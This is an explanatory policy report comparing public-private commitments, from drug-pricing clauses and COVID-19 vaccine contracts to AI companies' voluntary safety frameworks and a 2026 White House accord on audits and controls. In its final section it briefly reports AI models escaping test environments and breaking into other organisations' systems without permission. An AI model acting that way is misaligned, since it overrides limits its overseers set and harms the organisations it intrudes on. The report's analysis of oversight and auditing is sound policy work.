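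Opponents of the clause could make a better argument from the earlier figures. The number of agreements at least doubled every year from 1985 to 1989, then stopped growing just after the clause was introduced. But new programmes often grow quickly and then level off, and the rapid growth did not return after the clause was removed. The totals also count a minor project and a partnership on a major drug equally, so they could hide the loss of a few important partners. The clause clearly put off some companies, but the figures do not show that it caused a general collapse in joint research.

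### Agreeing terms before anyone knows the result

A government has the most bargaining power before it has paid. A company that still needs money, laboratories or trial volunteers may accept conditions that it would reject once it has a successful drug. But several NIH panellists warned that it was risky to negotiate a licence before knowing what the research would produce or how much each side would contribute.

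A formula can reduce this problem. If a company promises a percentage of sales or output, the amount owed depends on the product's success, which neither side has to predict. A promise to charge no more than other rich countries pay works similarly. If the company promises only a "reasonable" price, the argument over what that means is postponed until the product is on sale, when the government has already spent its money. AI companies that pledge a share of future gains face the same difficulty.

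### How Operation Warp Speed bought time

In August 2020, as politicians and campaigners called for fair prices for COVID-19 vaccines, Contreras recalled the 1989 experiment in *What Ever Happened to NIH's "Fair Pricing" Clause?* (2020). The US government was already signing contracts by then. In May it had launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments (GAO, *COVID-19*, 2022).

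A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because it would lose the money if the vaccine failed. Under Warp Speed, companies manufactured doses during the trials and overlapped trial phases that they would usually have run one after another. The government ordered doses in advance, so a company knew it would have a buyer if its vaccine worked. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how officials backed several candidates that provoked an immune response in different ways. If one approach failed, the others might still succeed.

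American regulators authorised two vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, seven months after the programme began and about a year after doctors first detected the virus. Both used messenger RNA (mRNA) to carry genetic instructions for making the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. One came from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, and the other from Moderna, a young company that had never sold a vaccine.

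*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces $31.9 billion, adjusted for inflation, that the US government spent on mRNA vaccines between 1985 and March 2022. About $29.2 billion bought two billion doses, including doses to donate abroad. During the pandemic, $2.2 billion paid for clinical trials and $108 million for manufacturing capacity and research. The government spent only $337 million before 2020, but that money supported discoveries the vaccines depended on. The main federal agency involved reported spending $40 billion on all types of COVID-19 vaccine through 2021.

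Researchers estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. This is the effect of the vaccines, not of Warp Speed, since companies would probably have developed some vaccines without it. Pfizer and BioNTech received $20.4 billion, mostly for doses, and reached authorisation in the same month as Moderna, which also had $1.7 billion of public money for its trials. An assured market may have been enough for a large company like Pfizer, while Moderna needed help to reach authorisation. Public Citizen's *Sharing the Vaccine Recipe* quotes Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's scientific head, as saying that "we held Moderna by the hand on a daily basis".

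### What Moderna's contract required

The government ordered its first 100 million doses from Moderna in August 2020, for up to $1.525 billion. The table shows the main terms of the contract, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2020) released in redacted form.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Price | $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021; options on 400 million more doses at $16.50 |
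| If the vaccine failed | The government could cancel, and Moderna could then claim a settlement |
| Patents | Moderna would own any inventions it made under the contract |
| Continued supply | If Moderna decided to stop making the vaccine or selling it to the government, or prepared to file for bankruptcy, the government could have another company make it without paying royalties |
| Use abroad | The government could use the doses only in the United States and at places such as embassies and military bases |

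The contract rewarded speed. Moderna qualified for the extra $3 because regulators authorised its vaccine six weeks before the deadline. The contract also gave the government a backup supplier, but only if Moderna had applied for authorisation and was abandoning the product for reasons other than clinical failure or safety.

The government had much less protection against a later price rise. The contract fixed a price only for the doses it covered, and its hidden passages, whatever they contain, did not stop Moderna from charging far more in 2023. Some other vaccine companies had accepted longer limits. Novavax agreed for five years not to sell its vaccine to other American customers for less than the Defense Department had paid, and Inovio accepted a similar six-year clause that was not limited to American customers, according to KEI's *Novavax and Inovio COVID-19 Vaccine Contracts Limit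 Prices Companies Can Charge*. These clauses guaranteed the government the lowest price but did not cap that price.

Moderna's contract included "march-in" rights, a standard condition of federal research funding. They let the government license an invention to others if its owner fails to make it available on reasonable terms. Campaigners think this covers excessive prices, but drug companies generally disagree. WNYC's *A Federal Coronavirus Vaccine Contract Released At Last, But Redactions Obscure Terms* noted that using these rights can take a long series of hearings and appeals. They also apply only to inventions made with federal money, so they would not cover patents Moderna had obtained privately.

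Other companies negotiated even weaker march-in terms. Pfizer's contract left out march-in rights, according to a report carried by LAist. KEI found that agreements with Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca and others removed two of the four legal grounds for using them. This bargaining suggests that the companies thought march-in rights might affect prices.

The restriction on foreign use was meant to protect Moderna from lawsuits, since the American law that shielded vaccine makers might not apply abroad. But it also kept the government from simply sending spare doses from this order to countries that needed them. Officials later bought separate doses for donation, including a billion from Pfizer and BioNTech at a much lower price than doses for Americans.

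The government might also have helped other countries make the vaccine. Public Citizen argued that a separate 2020 development contract appeared to let officials share much of Moderna's manufacturing recipe, because public money had paid for key production records. But the contract limited the sharing of information Moderna had developed at its own expense, and officials had blacked out the list of that information, so outsiders could not tell how much of the recipe the government could share.

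### The patent disputes

Moderna and NIH disagreed about who owned two parts of the vaccine. The first was a method of holding the spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. Scientists at NIH, Dartmouth and Scripps Research had developed it before the pandemic. At least seven other companies had already paid to use it when Moderna took a licence in December 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Moderna pays NIH $400M in COVID-19 vaccine licensing fees*. Moderna made a "catch-up payment" of $400 million, which NIH shared with Dartmouth and Scripps, and agreed to pay a low single-digit percentage of future sales. Pharmafile's *Moderna to pay $400m to US government over new COVID-19 vaccine license* puts Moderna's COVID-19 sales in 2021 and 2022 at about $36 billion, so the payment was roughly 1% of those sales.

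NIH and Moderna also disputed who had invented the vaccine's mRNA sequence. NIH wanted its scientists named as co-inventors, while Moderna credited only its own. In December 2021 Moderna held back a patent that officials had been ready to grant, to allow more time for talks. But Moderna's *Statement on Intellectual Property* explained that it had filed a further application, which preserved its claim. The 2022 licence settled the payment for the spike method but did not resolve who had invented the sequence.

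BioNTech agreed in December 2024 to pay NIH $791.5 million to settle a separate royalty dispute, according to ASCP's *BioNTech Enters Into Settlements With NIH, UPenn Over COVID-19 Vaccine Royalties* (2024). Together with Moderna's $400 million, this comes to nearly $1.2 billion, more than three times what the government had invested in mRNA vaccines before the pandemic. NIH could demand this money because its scientists had helped invent the technology and it held rights in the patents. The government spent much more on doses in 2020 and 2021, but that spending did not entitle it to these payments.

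Taxpayers may still have to pay for other companies' patents. Moderna's contract included a standard clause authorising it to use other people's inventions, and under American law the owner of such an invention may have to seek compensation from the government. In March 2026 Moderna settled lawsuits over its vaccine for $950 million and may pay up to $1.3 billion more, depending on an appeal, according to WBUR's *Moderna settles patent lawsuits over COVID vaccine for $950 million* (2026). Moderna argues in that appeal that the government should bear part of its liability.

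### Did the public pay twice?

The US government first paid about $16 a dose for Moderna's vaccine, then $26 for an updated version. By September 2023 the price had risen to $81.61, and to $128 for private buyers. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) argues that Americans had already borne much of the vaccine's cost and risk and should not have had to pay these prices too. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told a Senate committee that the higher price reflected the vaccine's value and would pay for new research, and that a company programme would help people without insurance. Ramachandran replies that Moderna had made over $20 billion in profit since the vaccine was authorised and had spent much of its money on share buybacks.

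The criticism that the public paid twice is only partly right. Lalani and colleagues found that Moderna received $10.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion bought doses. That $8.8 billion was mainly a purchase, since people received the doses. The criticism better fits the other $2 billion, the work of government scientists, and the risk the government took by ordering early. A private investor who had covered those expenses and taken that risk would normally have wanted a share of the later profits.

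Defenders of generous terms can reply that delay would have led to more deaths. COVID-19 vaccines prevented an estimated 1.1 million American deaths in their first year, or about 3,000 a day on average. If a dispute over future prices had delayed a contract by even a week, the harm might have outweighed any saving. Companies might also have refused stricter terms, since ten had rejected NIH's clause in the 1990s.

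It is less clear that price terms would have caused such a delay. Novavax and Inovio accepted limits, but neither had a vaccine authorised in December 2020, and companies with weaker prospects may have been readier to agree. Later agreements provide better evidence. In late 2021 Pfizer promised that the United States would pay no more for its antiviral pill Paxlovid than the lowest price among six other wealthy countries. In 2023 Regeneron accepted a similar term while still developing an antibody treatment, so the government no longer had to wait for a finished product before asking for such terms. According to Ramachandran, HHS then made these "fair pricing" provisions standard in its contracts for developing and buying medical products.

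These terms are more precise than the 1989 clause because officials can compare one price with another. But a company can meet the condition by raising its prices abroad. A standard clause still saves time in an emergency, when neither side wants to negotiate from scratch.

### Reserving vaccine before a pandemic

Price limits in American contracts do little for countries that cannot get any vaccine. Under the World Health Organization's (WHO) Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, companies that want samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential sign contracts with the WHO. In return for the samples, they pay contributions toward preparedness and reserve a share of their future pandemic vaccine for the WHO to distribute.

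A share of output suits a vaccine that does not exist yet, because the WHO does not have to guess which company will succeed or what a dose will cost. A company that promises one dose in ten would owe 50 million doses if it made 500 million, and nothing if its vaccine failed. The WHO also negotiates before the emergency, while companies still need the samples and no government is trying to buy every dose for its own people.

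Delivery would be the hardest part. Even if a company is willing to send its promised share abroad, the country that hosts its factory could block exports until its own citizens had been vaccinated. A contract between the company and the WHO cannot prevent this unless governments also agree to let the doses leave.

Newer technology has also weakened the WHO's bargaining position. A company that can design an mRNA vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence may not need a physical sample, and so may have no reason to sign.

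### The unfinished pandemic annex

Governments tried to extend this kind of exchange beyond influenza in the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. They left the most contentious part, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing annex, for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and gain fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Because the annex would cover sequences as well as samples, it could close the gap that mRNA technology has opened.

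In September 2026 negotiators still had not agreed which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, or how to set up an advisory group. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators were also discussing whether to leave out influenza viruses. Excluding them would spare influenza vaccine makers two overlapping sets of duties, but it would leave the sequence problem in the 2011 framework unsolved.

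Some delegations told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. But one of the treaty's original negotiators warned that delay could endanger the process (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In early November, Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

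The talks that month ended without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments reaffirmed their aim to put the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027. A treaty binds governments, not companies, so even if the assembly adopts the annex, vaccine makers will owe a share of their output only if they sign contracts or national laws require it.

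## AI safety commitments from 2023 to 2025

Leading AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but these were not legally binding, unlike a vaccine maker's contract with the WHO. In 2024, a partly different group of companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish the point at which a model would be too dangerous to release. By the end of 2025, the European Union and California both had laws that relied on the policies the companies published.

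### The White House commitments

In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the risks of AI. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, announced eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

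Officials consulted 20 other governments, according to AGORA's archived copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders that month. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that officials negotiated the terms with company executives, without public deliberation or approval by Congress. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that executives belonged in the conversation but "should not be leading" it.

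The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Other commitments were to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study social harms such as bias, and build AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

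Many of the commitments applied only to future models. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Those promises therefore did not cover existing products or new models that only matched GPT-4.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which made the commitments meaningful for companies with weaker models. But under new qualifications, companies had to test for particular dangers only where these were relevant to the model's abilities and use, and to share information only in ways consistent with their contracts. A company could therefore cite a confidentiality agreement with a business partner as a reason to tell the government less.

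Neither text provided for monitoring or penalties. *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, noted that there was no exact plan for holding the companies to account. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said the government would use "every lever" it had but that it needed legislation, so the background threat was a law that Congress had not yet written.

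The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action." The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. President Biden later issued an executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked its requirements in January 2025. The commitments formally remained in place, but with much less government backing.

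### What the companies did

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They used the White House's wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

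Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children" without specifying how. Meta received the point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The table lists the average score for each commitment and a reason to interpret it cautiously.

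| Commitment | Average score | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got full marks anyway |
| Public reports on models | 64% | Every company described its model's abilities, which also helps to sell it |
| Research on social harms | 55% | The wording was especially vague |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Every company got a point for joining a consortium that a government agency had set up |
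| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger listed |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero, although a reward works better if people know about it |
| Protecting models from theft | 17% | A company may not want to describe its security to thieves |

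The free marks for audio and images inflate the average, which falls from 53% to about 47% when that commitment is excluded for every company.

A low score may only mean that a company kept quiet, since just one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission. Eleven companies scored zero here, but some may have had excellent security and chosen not to describe it. Others largely did not develop models and had little to protect. (One table in the study gives an average of 23%, because it credits the software company Palantir, which the text counts among the zeros.) Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness could weaken security, but they note that for each of the three questions about weights, at least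 one company had published evidence, so the others could probably disclose more.

A high score does not prove that the pledge changed a company's behaviour. The study had no comparison group and did not measure what companies were doing before they signed. Its automated searches covered actions since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed and about 18 months before Apple did. The EPA's 33/50 programme had a similar problem because it counted pollution cuts from before its launch.

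The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments may have fitted the first group's existing business practices better, which would not be surprising, since that group had agreed the original terms with the White House. They recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done to meet such commitments, and say what they would have done anyway. These reports would help, although they would rely on each company's own account of its baseline.

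### Safety frameworks after Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made more specific promises to the British and South Korean governments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

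Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the terms. Each framework had to set the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them.

For example, a company might set a threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It would test each new model for this ability. If a model had it, the company would add safeguards, such as blocking certain requests and guarding the weights more closely. If no safeguards could bring the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

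Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul terms could require a company to stop developing or deploying a model, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. Governments would contribute "as appropriate", and a company could withhold sensitive commercial information from the public if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. The terms included no penalty for missing the deadline and did not require outside audits, which a White House accord would promise in 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

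The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise by the deadline. It gave no company a grade above B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, breaks down the group's results into six companies that had complied fully, four that had complied partly and six that had fallen short.

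Four more companies later joined. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ten of the 12 were original signatories. An undated earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Mistral AI, Inflection and Zhipu among the companies that had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on personal devices. These companies could still get credit for signing, which is a form of free-riding.

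The Seoul commitments probably changed what some companies published. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Seven of the other 13 original signatories then published frameworks. Some might have done so anyway to prepare for new laws, but this record is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores, because we know which companies had a policy beforehand.

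The new frameworks committed companies to much less than the Seoul terms might suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks described risks as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Most companies said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention any role for internal auditors.

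These scores need some caution because the study assessed documents, not what companies did, and one of its authors had helped to develop the standard it used. AI companies also have far less experience of managing catastrophic risks than airlines or nuclear plants do. Even so, a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best practice from each of its competitors' frameworks.

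### Companies rewriting their own promises

A published framework lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises, but the company can later change those promises. The Seoul terms allow a company to revise its approach if it publishes its reasons. It can revise even its promise not to deploy a model whose risks remain above the threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and twice more in the spring of 2025. Outside observers thought the May 2025 revision weakened several commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential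 Opacity* notes that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. The company replaced a fixed trigger with more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and external review. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions.

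A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the public may face the same dangers from a less careful developer. Thresholds written in 2023 may also turn out to measure the wrong things. But a company is most likely to feel pressure to release a dangerous model when its competitors are ahead, so a pledge that weakens under competition offers little protection when people most need it.

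Other companies have also revised their frameworks, and by December 2025 OpenAI was on its second version and Google DeepMind on its third. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions across the industry had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, although companies had promised at Seoul to explain such changes. Several frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking any promise.

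American car makers had a similar reason not to fit smog controls before their rivals did, until California required the controls on every new car. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down by itself unless regulators are involved.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which makes the code a form of co-regulation. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk.

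A company that refuses to sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. It therefore gains less by refusing than English shops did by staying out of the carrier-bag agreement.

The code is also more precise than the Seoul terms. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, and at least one level must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise, a model could exceed every threshold in a company's framework, and the company would have no published plan for handling a more dangerous one. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of precision for voluntary commitments, and one of them, Rishi Bommasani, also had a role in the code.

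The companies still define the levels, and a measurable level can be too lenient. For example, a company could promise to act only when a model helps novices complete every step of making a weapon, although help with the hardest step alone might be dangerous enough to justify action.

Co-regulation also raises the question of who decides what a law means in practice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research on the technical standards that support other parts of the AI Act. In those standards, specialists turn broad legal ideas such as fairness and human oversight into engineering requirements, with little of the political debate that produced the law. The same concern applies to a code that determines how companies can satisfy their duties. But legislators could hardly rewrite detailed thresholds for every new model, and they would need the developers' knowledge to do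 so. The paper's ratings, which are one analyst's judgement, are "strained" for both the legitimacy and the accountability of the AI Act and "failing" for those of voluntary commitments.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. Developers that ignored the Seoul deadline risked only embarrassment, but a developer covered by SB 53 breaks the law if it doesn't publish a framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

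GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Several companies already produced the kind of document that lawmakers made compulsory, so it was hard to argue that the requirement was impractical. The White House had hoped that its voluntary commitments would lead to legislation, and such promises did so in California before Congress had passed a comparable law. However, the companies had also shaped the model for their own regulation.

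SB 53 leaves each company to decide how much to promise in its framework. A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise not to release a model until it passes a particular test, but it would be hard to show a violation by a company that said only that it may consider a delay. The threat of a fine could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear. Even if a violation were clear, a company that expects to earn far more than $1 million from a new model might accept a fine of that size.

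The law also requires companies to report safety incidents, but it does not let officials stop a release. A company that must follow a framework can still rewrite it. After California adopted SB 53, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

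## The White House accord and the Paris Call of 2026

California's law lets each company choose its own safety promises, and Congress had passed no comparable law when a series of AI safety incidents came to light in 2026. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing failures. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's name covers ordinary AI too.

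Trump published the accord, which is less than 400 words long, on his social network, Truth Social. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) links to that copy. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording under the document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

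The six signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed. Microsoft is developing its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). If the accord prevents legislation, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit without having promised anything.

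### Zuckerberg's draft

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the idea came out of their conversation. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft round before the lunch. Huang helped to gather support, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

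A company covered by the accord therefore wrote its first version. This does not prove the terms are weak, since an executive knows better than most officials which controls a developer can build. But Zuckerberg told reporters he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and an accord that every competitor will sign can require little more than the most reluctant one will accept.

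### Four layers of checks

The accord asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems they were not meant to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
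3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

The second layer fills a gap, since most of the company safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied did not mention internal auditors. The fourth layer could also matter, because it gives bad news a route to directors that bypasses the managers who want to release a model. INPO's president had to create such a route himself when he wrote to the board about Peach Bottom.

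The third layer may add less than it seems to. Companies had already promised some outside testing in their 2023 commitments, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 provided for external review. The auditor's task is also narrow, because the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer chose to review one in every thousand actions its models take on the internet, an auditor could confirm this and give it a clean report, even if that is far too few to catch a break-in. Outside certification of Responsible Care had the same weakness.

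Unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord does not commit companies to setting a level of danger at which they would hold back a model.

### What "morally binding" leaves out

The accord creates no new legal duty, names no authority to supervise the companies and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He considered the audit the accord's most powerful tool but noted that an audit will not stop a model from hacking anyone.

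A promise can have some force even if there is no penalty for breaking it. Barbry also argued that companies cannot simply ignore such codes, particularly while demands for regulation are growing. Each chief executive signed by name, so a company that never hires an auditor will have to explain itself to journalists, customers and investors.

The threat of legislation behind the accord is weak, however. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. In 1999, by contrast, the European Commission said it would propose a law if car makers missed their target. The accord names no such trigger. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation. Congress is deadlocked. Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals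 obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

Asked about enforcement, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it is the obvious agency to act if a developer advertised controls it did not have. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that five days later Trump chose the FTC's chairman to help lead a new task force on AI, so the agency may still play a part.

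For now the companies probably have more to fear from private lawsuits. OpenAI faces a class action over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic warned investors before its planned share sale that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The accord could help either side in such cases. A victim could cite a company's signature as proof that the company knew what reasonable care required, while the company could cite a clean audit as proof that it had taken such care.

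### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the six companies met the government's task force and agreed on the dates in the table, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The White House statement lists Musk's company SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company will do | Layer |
|---|---|---|
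| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Second |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Third |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | First |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | First |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for the independent board committee to meet and check whether the company is complying | Fourth |

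These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But the pledges remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The last item is worded especially cautiously. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House said only that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

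The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what standards it will apply. The board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has had time to find anything. However, an auditor hired before the standards are final could point out gaps in them, if the company is willing to listen.

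The audit of a public company's accounts is a useful comparison, because it also involves internal checks, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. In the United States, an official oversight board registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies. Those firms apply published accounting standards, and each company must publish the auditor's opinion by a fixed date every year. The AI accord leaves all of this open:

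- Nobody outside the company has to approve the auditor. A developer could hire a respected specialist, or a consultancy that hopes to sell it other services.
- The accord does not list what the auditor may see. Testing a finished model through its public interface is very different from reading training records, incident logs and staff messages.
- The auditor reports to the board committee. No term requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government.
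- The companies agreed on a date for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit. A company could meet every deadline in the table and have no audit report a year later.

This is an external audit, not independent verification, because the company chooses the auditor and is free to pay or replace it. Experimental evidence from factory inspections in India suggests that auditors report more honestly when the factory neither picks nor pays them. Even INPO's inspectors are more independent, because no single utility can dismiss them.

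### The government's side of the bargain

The government offered to hold back from regulating the companies. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The White House had taken the same approach to testing. An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day review window, in which companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order did not let the government approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). If the agencies found that a model could attack a power grid, they could warn the developer and try to persuade it to delay the release.

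On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House, and a voluntary framework for frontier models emerged. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller AI developers were unhappy. The government has good reason to hide some details of a security test, because an attacker could use them and a developer could train a model to pass. But those reasons do not justify hiding who takes part, what the government may ask for or what happens after a bad result. Companies that were not at the meeting cannot prepare for rules they have not read, and the public cannot tell whether anyone follows them.

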